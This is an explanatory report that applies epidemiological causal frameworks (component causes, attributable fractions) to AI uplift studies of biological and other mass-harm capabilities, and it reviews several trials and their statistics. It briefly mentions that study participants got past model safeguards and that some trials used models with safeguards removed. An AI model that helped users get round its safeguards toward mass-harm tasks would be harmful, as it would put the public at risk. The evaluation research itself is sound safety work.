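# Attributing extreme harm to an AI model that supplies only some of the necessary causes

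## What does it mean for a model to supply one cause among several?

Large language models are AI systems that answer questions, write code and carry out tasks for users. A system that helps a student with chemistry might also help someone who wants to hurt a great many people, so developers and governments test these models for dangerous abilities. Some laws now depend on the results. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lists the European Union's AI Act, which mandates evaluations of the most capable models, and state laws in New York and California, which require developers to report publicly on their safety evaluations.

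In many of the scenarios that worry evaluators, the model supplies only part of what the harm requires. It explains a step or corrects a mistake in one, and people, materials and other tools supply the rest. A harm pathway is the sequence of necessary steps that leads from an actor's intention to the harm. Suppose a test shows that a model gives reliable help with one step out of six. The other five steps are also necessary, so blaming the model for the whole outcome looks excessive. But if that reasoning cleared the model, it would also clear every other contributor, which would imply that nothing caused the harm.

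Hardly any disease has a single cause, so epidemiologists have developed a fairly precise vocabulary for causes that act together. Much of it also applies to harms involving AI models. Before applying it, this section describes what AI evaluators currently measure.

### What evaluators measure

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, usually without measuring what a person achieves with it. The most common kind is a benchmark, which is a fixed set of problems, typically scored automatically. According to the glossary in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a high benchmark score does not imply that the model's users will do better on real tasks.

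Uplift is the improvement in what people achieve with a model over what they achieve without it. Organisations define the word differently. According to the same paper, the research institute RAND applies it to any gain in human performance from AI access, while the UK AI Safety Institute ties it to bad actors and harmful tasks. OpenAI has rarely used the term, and when it has, it meant differences between versions of a model, not changes in human performance. The paper avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word implies an improvement, when access to a model may change nothing or make people worse at the task.

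An uplift study is an experiment that compares people who have access to a model with people who do not, usually with access assigned at random. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners about 16 such studies. Fifteen of the studies were randomized controlled trials, and seven aimed at least partly to assess worst-case misuse. Paskov and colleagues use the term "human uplift study" because it is established in the field, but they call it a misnomer because some of these studies find no uplift.

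The baseline is the set of tools and knowledge that an evaluator assumes people have without the model. The same model can have different uplift figures depending on whether the control group has a search engine or nothing. Researchers also use "baseline" to mean a measurement of the same people before they get the model, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* points out that such a measurement cannot replace a randomized control group.

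All of these terms describe performance on a task. A claim about the harm also requires an account of how the task combines with the other necessary causes.

### Sufficient and component causes

The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman proposed such an account in 1976, the sufficient-component cause model. (This report calls it a "framework" below, to keep "model" for AI systems.) Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, introduce it with a light switch. People learn from childhood to think of the switch as the cause of the light, because the light comes on when someone turns it. But the light also needs power to the circuit, good wiring and a working bulb, and if a storm has brought down the lines, the switch does nothing. People single out the switch because it is usually the last factor to act, and they overlook the wiring, which was there all along.

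A sufficient cause is a minimal set of conditions that together bring about an outcome. "Minimal" means that if any condition is removed, the rest no longer bring about the outcome. Each condition in the set is a component cause, and the others are its causal complement. For a light switch, the causal complement is the power, the wiring and the bulb.

In Rothman and Greenland's second example, a person suffers a head injury that permanently disturbs their balance, and many years later they fall on an icy path and break a hip. The old injury and the ice both played a part, and perhaps the shoes, the wind, the person's weight and the lack of a handrail did too. The injury and the ice interacted even though decades may separate them, because in this framework causes interact if they belong to the same sufficient cause.

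An absence can also be a cause, as the missing handrail shows. The teaching article *Educational note* quotes Rothman's 1976 definition of a cause as any act, event or state of nature that "initiates or permits", alone or with other causes, the sequence leading to the effect.

A necessary cause is a component present in every sufficient cause of the outcome. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*, a 2005 article, uses Rothman's example of cholera. Drinking contaminated water is not enough to cause the disease, but it is necessary if every mechanism that leads to cholera includes it. Rothman and Greenland observe that most of the causes epidemiologists identify are neither necessary nor sufficient, and that blocking one can still prevent a substantial amount of disease. Blocking a component prevents the cases that depended on it, although other cases will still arise by other routes.

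None of this literature was written with AI in mind, so applying its definitions to models is an interpretation. Under that interpretation, a model that helps someone complete one step of a harm pathway is a component cause of the harm if the harm occurs and the help contributed to it. The model is a necessary cause of that type of harm only if no textbook, hired expert or rival model could ever replace it, which will seldom be true. An evaluator learns very little from the fact that the model is not a sufficient cause, because nothing else on the pathway is sufficient either.

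Rothman and Greenland argue that "smoking" is too imprecise a term for a causal statement, which has to specify the kind of tobacco, the filter, how the person inhales and for how many years. "Access to a model" is at least as imprecise. The model might or might not have safeguards, and the user might be experienced or might never have written a prompt. The developer may also update the system partway through an experiment. Paskov and colleagues discuss this problem as a threat to "intervention fidelity", the match between the treatment that researchers specified and the one that participants received.

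The philosopher J. L. Mackie described much the same structure before Rothman did, and *Unraveling Causality* (Suzuki, 2025) presents the two accounts side by side. For Mackie, a cause is typically a necessary part of a set of conditions that is sufficient for the result, where some other set would also have been sufficient. Philosophers call such a part an INUS condition, from the initials of "insufficient", "necessary", "unnecessary" and "sufficient". "Necessary" here means needed *within its set*, which is true of every component cause. Epidemiologists use the word more strictly, for a cause that appears in every sufficient set.

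### Why the same help can count for little or a lot

Epidemiologists usually measure the strength of a cause by how much the frequency of disease changes when the cause enters a population. Rothman and Greenland argue that this strength depends on how common the other causes that a cause needs to produce disease (its causal complement) are in that population at that time, so it is mostly not a property of the cause itself. The measured effect can rise or fall while the mechanism stays the same.

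A model's measured effect can vary widely with how many people already have the other necessary causes. In a hypothetical example, two populations each contain 100 people attempting the same task. In the first, 2 people have everything they need except what the model supplies. In the second, 20 people do. Nobody in either population has another way to succeed. If everyone gets access to the model, it supplies the last necessary cause for 2 people in the first population and 20 in the second. The measured effect is ten times larger in the second population, even though the model gives the same answers in both and the answers work in the same way.

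The calculation is slightly more complicated when the outcome can occur without the exposure. In *Sufficient component cause simulations*, Kezios and Hayes-Larson (2023) give the formula for an exposure that never prevents the outcome. The risk with the exposure is the share of people who have its complement (the other causes it needs to produce the outcome), plus the share who can complete some other sufficient cause, minus the share in both groups. The risk without the exposure is the share who can complete another sufficient cause. Their example is low education as a cause of dementia. They assume that 6% of people have the complement of low education, that 10% have another sufficient cause, and that the two are independent, so 0.6% have both. The risk is then 15.4% with low education and 10% without it, a ratio of 1.54. An analyst can simulate a larger effect by making the complement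 more common, without changing the mechanism.

If 10 people in 100 in each of the two invented populations also have another route, again independently, the same formula gives these figures:

| Invented population | Hold the model's complement | Succeed without the model | Succeed with the model | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 in 100 | 10 in 100 | 11.8 in 100 | 1.8 in 100 | 1.18 |
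| Second | 20 in 100 | 10 in 100 | 28 in 100 | 18 in 100 | 2.8 |

An evaluator who tested only the first population might well report, correctly for that population, that the model makes little difference.

The result of an uplift study therefore seems to describe the model together with its participants and whatever the experimenters provided. If the experimenters give every participant a stocked workplace, the prevalence of that component is 100% in the study, but it could be far lower outside. The study can also err in the other direction if it recruits beginners who lack a skill that the actors of real concern already have. Paskov and colleagues make a closely related point about external validity, which is whether an effect found in one group carries over to others. They name as threats a sample that differs from the population the decision is about, and baselines that shift over time.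 Putting this in terms of causal complements is an interpretation, but it helps identify which differences between the study and the world matter. A difference in who has the other components directly changes how much the model adds, while a difference in age or nationality may be harmless.

For the same reason, test results can become outdated even when the model hasn't changed. The effect of access to an old model grows if another component of a pathway becomes cheap or easy to find, and shrinks if alternatives to the model become common.

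### Two causal questions

A person can ask what a given cause does or what produced a given outcome. Suzuki phrases these questions as "what if?" and "why does it happen?" and assigns each to a different formal approach.

Researchers who work with potential outcomes take up the first. For each person, they consider two possible outcomes, one with the exposure and one without it, and call the difference the effect. Only one of these can be observed, because nobody can be both exposed and unexposed at the same time. The two outcomes together place each person in one of four types. "Doomed" people get the outcome either way, "immune" people never get it, "causal" people get it only with the exposure, and "preventive" people get it only without the exposure.

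Random assignment lets researchers estimate the average effect without knowing anyone's type. Uplift studies do this, and Paskov and colleagues place them within the potential-outcomes approach. The average can hide opposing effects. In a cohort that Suzuki invents for illustration, 25 in every 100 exposed people get the outcome only because of the exposure, while another 20 avoid it only because of the exposure, so the exposure raises the group's risk by just 5 percentage points. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* raises the same concern about trials of AI, where an average effect near zero is compatible with large gains for some users and large losses for others.

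The component-cause framework addresses the second question and draws finer distinctions. A single exposure gives three kinds of sufficient cause: those that include the exposure, those that include its absence, and those to which it is irrelevant. A person may have the other components needed for any combination of these kinds, including none, which makes eight possibilities. Five of the eight fall under the single type "doomed".

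Suppose an actor lacks one piece of knowledge and could get it from a model today or from an acquaintance next month. Over one year, this actor is "doomed" in the technical sense, meaning the harm occurs with or without the model, so the model has no effect on the year's risk. Yet if the actor used the model, it was part of the set of causes that produced the harm. It was also a cause by Rothman and Greenland's definition, which includes anything without which the event would have come later. These conclusions are compatible, and an evaluator who treats one as settling the other has made a mistake.

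Not everyone thinks the second framework is needed. Gatto and Campbell (2010), in *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective*, used it to explain cases like the one above, where a person acquires the components of more than one sufficient cause. Poole (2010), in *How many are affected?*, replied that the basic idea is not very complicated, since it is just that an exposure hastens an outcome without changing the risk over some chosen period. Poole doubted that this needs explaining in terms "any deeper than those of potential outcomes".

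Poole also found an inconsistency in their worked example. One imaginary patient completes a sufficient cause of liver cancer in year 4 and a second one in year 8, but gets cancer only once. If a sufficient cause inevitably produces its outcome, this is impossible, and some component of the second set must have been missing. Poole concludes that users of the framework should state when each component occurs and should allow different sufficient causes to share components.

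Gatto, Campbell and Schwartz (2010), in *Author's response to Poole, C. Commentary*, defended the simplifications as harmless to the argument. They also replied that potential outcomes let a researcher count the types of people in a population without seeing what determines the counts. Gatto and Campbell's original paper has figures that illustrate this. Suppose that an exposed person needs one further component to complete the first sufficient cause and two different ones to complete the second, and that each of the three occurs independently in 40% of people. Then 6.4% of exposed people complete both sets. If the two sets share a component, so that only two further components are needed in all, the figure rises to 16%. The share of "doomed" people is 16% in both cases, because the second set takes two components either way, but the share of "causal" people, who get the outcome only with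 the exposure, falls from 33.6% to 24%. Someone who knew only the potential outcomes would see that fall without knowing why it happened.

Poole has the stronger argument where data are concerned. A trial yields averages, and several mechanisms usually fit the same average. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* concludes that the component-cause framework matters more for concepts than for inference. But evaluators of AI models usually want to apply a trial's result to actors who will never be recruited into a study and who will have other tools, perhaps two years later. To do that, they need some view of what produced the trial's counts. The framework gives them a list of what to find out, though they may not be able to find it out.

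### Where the two literatures meet

Less published work crosses this boundary than one might expect. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) comes closest in spirit. It treats AI as an exposure that affects population health, as air pollution does, and separates direct use of AI tools from the exposure people get through institutions and algorithms whether or not they use AI. One of the causal roles it describes, in which AI changes the strength of another cause's effect, is close to the idea of a complement. But the paper focuses on topics like depression and the quality of health advice, and its methods come from environmental epidemiology.

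In work on AI risk, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) divides a modelled increase in cyber risk among its contributing factors using Shapley values, a method for splitting a total into shares that add up to it. Epidemiologists have strong views on whether causes of harm have shares that add up. *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (2024) raises what is essentially the component-cause objection when it argues that confining catastrophic events to those "directly caused by an AI model" overlooks indirect and contributing causes.

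Non-exhaustive searches of the preprint literature found no paper that applies the full framework, including complements, measures of interaction and disputes over attribution, to uplift studies, though one may exist. Most of the links between the two fields are therefore interpretation. Links drawn by a named source are credited to that source. The rest are labeled as interpretations and deserve less trust.

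## What have uplift studies measured and found?

Most public uplift studies that bear on mass harm concern biology, and their results vary with the task. Models have helped novices a great deal with difficult written questions and less consistently with drafting plans. In laboratories, the benefit has been either small or too uncertain to measure well. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which compares companies' biological risk tests, reports a similar pattern. It rates help with information as large and close to the ceiling of current tests, help with design as substantial, and help with the full chain of steps as "low, uncertain, and non-monotonic", meaning that newer models do not always score higher.

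The gradient is tentative because the studies differ in their models, participants and scales as well as their tasks. Each study also measured a stand-in for only part of a harm pathway.

### Questions answered at a computer

The largest effects come from tests that people take at a desk. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave hard biology problems from eight benchmarks to 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. ("In silico" means on a computer, and "dual-use" knowledge can be used for good or harm.) Some problems were multiple choice, and the longest allowed up to 13 hours. In the control condition, people could search the web but not use language models. In the other, they could also use several leading models from mid-2025, as much or as little as they liked. Ten participants, with backgrounds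 such as English and psychology, alternated between conditions from task to task. The other 47 had scientific backgrounds and could program, and each worked in only one condition.

The abstract reports the main result as 4.16 times greater accuracy, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) from 2.63 to 6.87, but the body of the paper identifies this figure as an odds ratio. Odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one, and a ratio of odds exaggerates the ratio of the chances themselves. Adjusted accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, so people with models were right about three and a half times as often. That is still a large gain, and the whole confidence interval is well above 1, the odds ratio that would mean no effect.

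Participants with models did better on seven of the eight benchmarks. The exception was a long design exercise, where they scored 0.53 and the controls scored 0.58, a difference that chance could easily explain. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper for that exercise, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that finding this paper was the main thing a model could have contributed. In component-cause terms, one interpretation is that the model's measured effect disappeared because the experimenters supplied the same component. Another problem was that the instructions to participants left out a required section, so the researchers scored people on seven criteria and models on ten.

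On most of the benchmarks, novices with models did worse than the models did alone, which complicates all the other findings. On a test of molecular biology techniques, for example, models alone scored 0.49 and novices with models 0.25. The novices evidently failed to get, or to accept, the best answers available to them. The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many fields, where assisted novices scored 0.28 and the best model alone 0.21. That exception is weak because a few participants had found some of the exam's questions online.

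A benchmark score would therefore have overstated what these novices achieved with the models' help. The uplift figure probably understates what a more skilful user would achieve with the same models. Skill in using a model is one of the causes necessary for it to have an effect, and study participants will differ in that skill from the people evaluators worry about.

Zhang and colleagues also report that assisted novices beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. The comparison was not quite even, since experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and novices had up to 90 minutes on the same kinds of test. The scores are a proxy for the knowledge, design and troubleshooting that several steps of a biological pathway require, but nobody in the study had to obtain or handle any materials.

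### Plans written on paper

In a planning study, participants act as attackers (a "red team") and write down what they would do, and experts grade the plans. The best-known early example is RAND's 2024 red-team study. The researchers randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack with either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. They found no significant difference in how viable the plans were (p = 0.64, meaning that a difference at least as large as the observed one would occur 64% of the time if the model had no effect). The models dated from the summer of 2023, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

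Later planning trials have mostly found some benefit. OpenAI's 2024 comparison of experts and students found at most a mild benefit. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other participants also had a version of Claude, Anthropic's model, without its safeguards. Biodefence experts graded the plans against a detailed rubric. Participants with the Claude 4 models scored much higher than the control group and made far fewer critical errors. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, report scores 2.53 times the control group's with Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, based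 on only eight to ten people in each condition.

Anthropic has also run trials with experts. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, the ratio of scores with the model to scores without it rose from 1.82 for Opus 4 to 1.97 for Opus 4.5, just short of the threshold of 2 that the company had set in advance. Anthropic then judged the next version, Opus 4.6, to be slightly less helpful, with more critical errors. A trial would have to be very precise to distinguish a ratio of 1.97 from 2, so narrowly crossing or missing such a threshold is weak evidence about the model.

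Developers' more recent results are similar. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* quotes one assessment of a 2026 model as "No single plan judged both highly uplifted and likely to succeed", and another as finding "modest" biological uplift. Under the first finding, the model could still have greatly improved some plans that remained unlikely to succeed, and other plans could have been good without much help from it. The plans that matter for attributing harm to the model are those that would work but would not have worked without it, and the graders found none.

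Gupta and colleagues ran by far the largest planning study. Most of them worked at Amazon, whose unreleased model they were testing. The study covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) scenarios. They report 527 participants, although the group sizes in their table add up to 531. In three of the four fields, participants needed some relevant education but less than a degree in the subject. One group planned with the model from the start, another used only ordinary internet search, and a third planned without the model on one day and revised the same plans with it the next. Experts who did not know which plans had involved the model then graded each plan four to six times.

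This design separates help in creating a plan from help in revising one, which Gupta and colleagues call generative and revisionist uplift. To measure generative uplift, they compared people who had the model from the outset with everyone who planned without it. To measure revisionist uplift, they compared the third group's second-day plans with its first-day plans. In at least one field the two effects were significant in opposite directions, so an evaluator who measured only one could easily have reported the wrong sign for the other.

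The revision comparison is weak, however, because no group revised its plans without the model. The third group had four more hours on the second day and came back to its work after a break, and either could improve a plan. The estimate therefore mixes the model's help with the benefit of a second session. The comparison for creating a plan doesn't have this problem, because both groups worked on the first day.

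Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as "material" only if a measure improved significantly, after a correction for testing many measures at once, and by at least a tenth of the measure's range. The improvement had to appear in both creating and revising plans. Only the radiological field met this standard. There was no material uplift in the biological and nuclear fields. In the chemical field, the model gave some help with revising the non-scientific parts of plans but none with the technical parts. Amazon then added safeguards and repeated the tests, and the revised model no longer exceeded the limits.

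The same study found that expert-level instruction did not always produce material uplift. The share of expert ratings that judged the model's instruction expert-level ranged from 19% to 69% across the four fields, above the study's 10% threshold in each. Yet three of the fields showed no material uplift. These included the chemical field, which had the highest share of expert-level ratings, possibly because the control group could find enough of the same information by searching, or because participants did not turn good instruction into better plans. The published totals cannot distinguish between these explanations.

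Gupta and colleagues also asked whether the plans were reliable enough, and set the pass mark for each field from historical records of plots. On average, the experts estimated a 23% chance that a radiological plan would succeed in delivering the weapon, against a pass mark of 7%. For a chemical plan, they estimated 11%, against a pass mark of 55%. The radiological plans passed and the chemical plans failed mainly because the pass marks were so different, and the radiological mark rests on 3 cases out of 42.

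Planning studies come closest to covering every step of a pathway, but they test only written plans. Graders in this study were told to judge each step as though all the earlier steps had succeeded.

### Work done in a laboratory

Biologists often attribute the gap between describing a procedure and carrying it out to tacit knowledge, the know-how that people acquire by practice and find hard to put into words. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public test of whether language models help with the practical work. The study randomly assigned 153 people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques to two groups. One group of 77 used language models and the internet, and the other 76 people used the internet alone. Participants worked by themselves in a laboratory, in 39 four-hour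 sessions over eight weeks. Their five tasks together imitated the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, but the tasks were kept separate and used harmless materials.

The researchers had registered their main outcome in advance, which was completing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). Results for the separate tasks leaned the other way:

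| Outcome in the trial by Hong and colleagues | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) | Ratio of success rates (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Measuring small volumes | 4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Growing cells (core) | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA (core) | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
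| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

Every interval includes "no difference". Growing cells comes closest to an exception, and the advantage on that task became statistically significant, at 80% against 63%, when the researchers counted only people who had attended at least 35 sessions. That analysis is less reliable than the main one because people who stay to the end are no longer a random selection. The researchers also did not correct for testing several tasks, which makes it more likely that at least one result will look significant by chance.

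Hong and colleagues broke four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the group with models had the higher completion rate on 21 of them. That group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Whether finishing sooner makes a model a cause of the result is a separate question with its own literature.

Researchers still disagree about why the benefit was so small. Participants in both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, which fits the idea that people learn laboratory skills by watching. But Hong and colleagues also found that the models often recommended the wrong materials for assembling DNA. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the participants' transcripts for RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* reports that the models often gave incorrect advice, so the lack of tacit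 knowledge was not the only barrier. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice.

Why participants failed matters for attribution. If the missing component was hands-on skill, better models would change little until people had another way to acquire it. If many participants failed because the advice was wrong, the models of 2025 were not reliably supplying their own component, and a more accurate model could have a larger effect on the same people in the same laboratory. The transcripts make the second explanation more plausible, but only a new trial could show how much the better advice would help a novice.

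*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller trial that found more sign of uplift. The participants were ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States who had never worked in a biology laboratory. They attempted a three-day procedure for getting bacteria to produce a harmless protein, five using the internet and OpenAI's o1 model and five using the internet alone. On the first attempt, three of the five with the model finished, compared with one of the five without it. If the model made no difference, the model group would still have at least three of the four successes about 26% of the time by chance.

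The second attempt is harder to interpret. Romero-Severson and colleagues write that one more person in the control group succeeded, which would make two, but then give the total as three of five. The total for the group with the model was four of five. Each person accounts for 20 percentage points of a group's success rate, so the discrepancy matters. Staff also helped participants who got stuck, as the design intended, so the results after that point don't show what people could do by themselves.

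Anthropic ran a similar pilot in 2024, with eight people and basic laboratory procedures, and saw no sign of uplift. Everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet. The result therefore gives almost no information about models, since a model can't measurably help people who would succeed without it. The trial by Hong and colleagues had the opposite problem, because almost everyone failed the full sequence. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend tasks that very few people can finish without AI. This addresses the problem with easy tasks like Anthropic's, but it works only if a fair number of people can finish the tasks with AI.

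All three trials stand for the hands-on part of a pathway, under favourable conditions. In each of them the researchers provided the laboratory.

### "No significant difference" and "no effect"

The trial by Hong and colleagues gave no evidence that AI helped novices complete the full sequence, but it also gave little evidence against a modest benefit. A one-sided test for improvement on the main outcome gave a p-value of 0.759, which means that if models were no use at all, results at least this favourable to them would turn up about three times in four. A modest benefit could also quite easily have produced the same nine successes. The trial therefore doesn't support the statement "AI doesn't help novices in the lab", though newspapers and policy papers could easily report it that way.

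The confidence interval is more informative than the p-value. It runs from −9.9 to 6.9 percentage points, so the data are compatible with model access lowering the success rate, having no effect, raising it modestly, or roughly doubling it, from 6.6% to about 13.5%.

However, the expected gains are well outside the interval. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would finish, a gain of 21.6 percentage points. Experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%, a gain of 15 points. METR (2026), an AI evaluation organisation with a senior author on the trial, argues in a post that the result settled a major disagreement about how much novices can do unaided, which would make a future finding of a 15-point gain much easier to interpret.

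The trial does not rule out the expected benefit when it is measured as a ratio. The researchers' planning figures imply that models would multiply the success rate by about 2.1, and the forecasters' figures imply 2.25. Both are inside the interval for the ratio, which runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The same nine successes rule out the expected benefit in percentage points because success was much rarer than anyone had predicted, so even a large multiple would add few percentage points. Anyone who cites the trial as evidence for or against uplift should therefore say which scale they mean.

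The low success rate also explains the trial's low statistical power. Power is the probability that a study will find a significant result if a real effect of a given size exists, and researchers usually aim for 80% or 90%. From the success rate observed in the internet group, Hong and colleagues calculated that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

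The researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that access to language models multiplies success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62 and a probability of about 86% that the effect is positive. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a result from the original plan. Still, a small benefit seems more likely than none. The estimate is for one typical task, and risk models are needed to work out how a gain at one step affects a whole sequence.

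The same caution applies to the planning studies. The RAND study's p-value of 0.64, from 15 teams, doesn't show how large a benefit the study could have missed. Gupta and colleagues report no material uplift in a field when no single measure passed all of their tests, which is a demanding standard. The help with revising chemical plans didn't meet that standard but may still have been real.

Romero-Severson and colleagues draw a more radical conclusion from the difficulty of recruiting enough participants. They argue that people differ too much in aptitude and motivation for formal hypothesis tests to make sense in this field, and that researchers should focus on describing in detail where people get stuck and how they use the model. Such descriptions can reveal mechanisms, as the transcripts from the larger trial did. But ten participants are too few to show how often an effect occurs, and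 a developer needs some idea of that frequency when deciding whether to release a model. The trial by Hong and colleagues collected both kinds of evidence, and the descriptions have been more useful so far.

### Users, refusals and old models

Safeguards can distort a study's results whatever its sample size, because when a model refuses to help, the study measures the safeguards along with the model. Hong and colleagues used models without the usual safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous content), and Anthropic gave its participants a version of Claude without safeguards. Zhang and colleagues did neither, but about 90% of their participants who used models showed no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards. In the long design exercise, however, two of the four models refused most or all requests when running alone. The researchers scored each refusal as zero, which distorted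 one comparison by making the models look less capable than they were.

Whether an uplift trial should keep the model's safeguards in place depends on what it is meant to estimate. A trial with safeguards estimates what the released product would add, at least for people no better than the participants at getting around them. Removing the safeguards allows a trial to estimate what the model could add if they failed. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, notes that a study of a model's maximum performance may need the version without safeguards.

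Participants' skill with AI is harder to control. Most researchers interviewed for *STREAM (ChemBio)* thought that participants in safety tests should have AI training or already know such tools. Many had seen participants use models less than expected, and some had seen participants rely on them too much. Hong and colleagues gave both groups four hours of training, but use still varied enormously. Forty per cent of the model group never uploaded an image. Participants who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, but the amount of use was not randomised. People who are struggling may well ask more questions, which would hide a benefit.

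Participants also know whether they have a model, since no placebo exists. Zhang and colleagues warn that participants' expectations may therefore have affected the results. In the laboratory trial, belief in the models fell among people using them and rose among people who were not.

Models change faster than studies can measure their effects. Hong and colleagues ran their trial between June and August 2025 and published it in February 2026. Two new models came out during the trial and participants could use them, so the treatment changed before the trial ended. By November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* had compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, both much newer than any model in the published trials, on 100 tasks of interpreting raw laboratory data. This capability evaluation had no human users, so it shows that models have advanced but not how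 much a novice would gain from them. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review published in September, adds that software that lets a model plan and use other tools can make it more capable than the model alone, whereas participants in the laboratory trials mostly had a chat window.

*RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), RAND's report on the interview study mentioned earlier, describes solutions that are starting to appear. A standard library of tasks would let researchers repeat a test when a new model arrives, and infrastructure for tracking versions would record which system participants used. Both would make trials easier to compare over time, but neither would make a trial quicker.

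METR proposes repeating such trials about every six months to check whether benchmark scores still predict what people can do. In its experience, the main obstacle is a shortage of people who can run them well, more than cost. It also recommends starting pilot studies with experts now, because studies with experts will be much harder to design. The published laboratory trials all used novices, who bring far fewer of the other components than experts do.

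### What no study observes

None of these studies observed the harm, and ethical ones never will. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge this, calling the gap between a plan and its execution an "irreducible property" of the research. What each study did observe is one outcome, in conditions where the researchers had already supplied some of the other causes:

| Study | What participants did | What the researchers supplied | What nobody had to do |
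|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Answered questions, wrote code | The problems, and for one task the key paper | Obtain materials or do physical work |
| Gupta and colleagues | Wrote and revised plans | The scenario and the goal | Carry out any step |
| Hong and colleagues | Did separate laboratory tasks | A laboratory and a stock of materials | Obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks together |
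| Romero-Severson and colleagues | Did one harmless procedure | Equipment, materials and help when stuck | Obtain materials or work without supervision |

The last column lists necessary steps, and a model might help with some of them and be useless for others. A positive result in one of these studies shows that a model can supply a component to people like the participants. None of the trials collected data on how many people with harmful intentions lack only that component. The participants were students, office workers and laboratory staff. Nobody was trying to stop them, and none of them had to keep going alone for months after a failure. In the study by Gupta and colleagues, experts estimated how likely the authorities would be to intervene, but they were judging written plans, and there were no actual attempts to check their estimates against.

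## Can each cause be given its share of the harm?

If someone could count the harms that uplift studies never observe, an evaluator would probably want to know what proportion to attribute to the model. Epidemiologists have a standard measure for this, the attributable fraction, but they have spent decades correcting people who assume that the fractions for different causes must add up to 100%.

### The fraction and its formulas

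The attributable fraction is the proportion of cases attributed to a cause, usually measured as the proportion that would not have occurred without it. Among people exposed to the cause, the formula is:

(R1 − R0) / R1

R1 is the risk of the outcome among exposed people over a stated period. R0 is the risk the same people would have had over that period without the exposure. Researchers estimate R0 from similar people who were not exposed. An equivalent formula is (RR − 1) / RR, where RR is the risk ratio, R1 divided by R0. If an exposure doubles the risk, half of the cases among exposed people are attributable to it.

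In a whole population, where some people are exposed and others are not, the fraction is (R − R0) / R. Here R is the risk in the population as it is, and R0 is the risk if nobody were exposed. Benichou (2007), in *Biostatistics and epidemiology*, gives an equivalent version:

p(RR − 1) / (1 + p(RR − 1))

The new symbol, p, is the proportion of the population exposed. In Benichou's invented cohort, the risk is 40% with the exposure and 20% without it, so RR is 2 and the fraction among exposed people is 50%. If a tenth of the population is exposed, the population fraction is 9.1%. Both versions also work with rates, which count cases per year of observation.

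Like other measures of effect, the attributable fraction depends on how common the cause's complement is. In one of the first section's two invented populations, the model raised the risk from 10 in 100 to 11.8 in 100, an attributable fraction of 15%. In the other, it raised the risk from 10 in 100 to 28 in 100, a fraction of 64%.

### Why the fractions add up to more than 100%

Rothman and Greenland explain the arithmetic with hypothetical rates of head and neck cancer, in cases per 100,000 person-years (100,000 people observed for one year, for example):

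| | Does not drink alcohol | Drinks alcohol |
|---|---|---|
| Does not smoke | 1 | 3 |
| Smokes | 4 | 12 |

Suppose all the differences in rate are causal. People who both smoke and drink have a rate of 12. If they had not smoked, their rate would have been 3, so 9 of every 12 cases, or 75%, are attributable to smoking. If they had smoked but not drunk, their rate would have been 4, so 8 of every 12, or 67%, are attributable to drinking. The two fractions add up to 142%.

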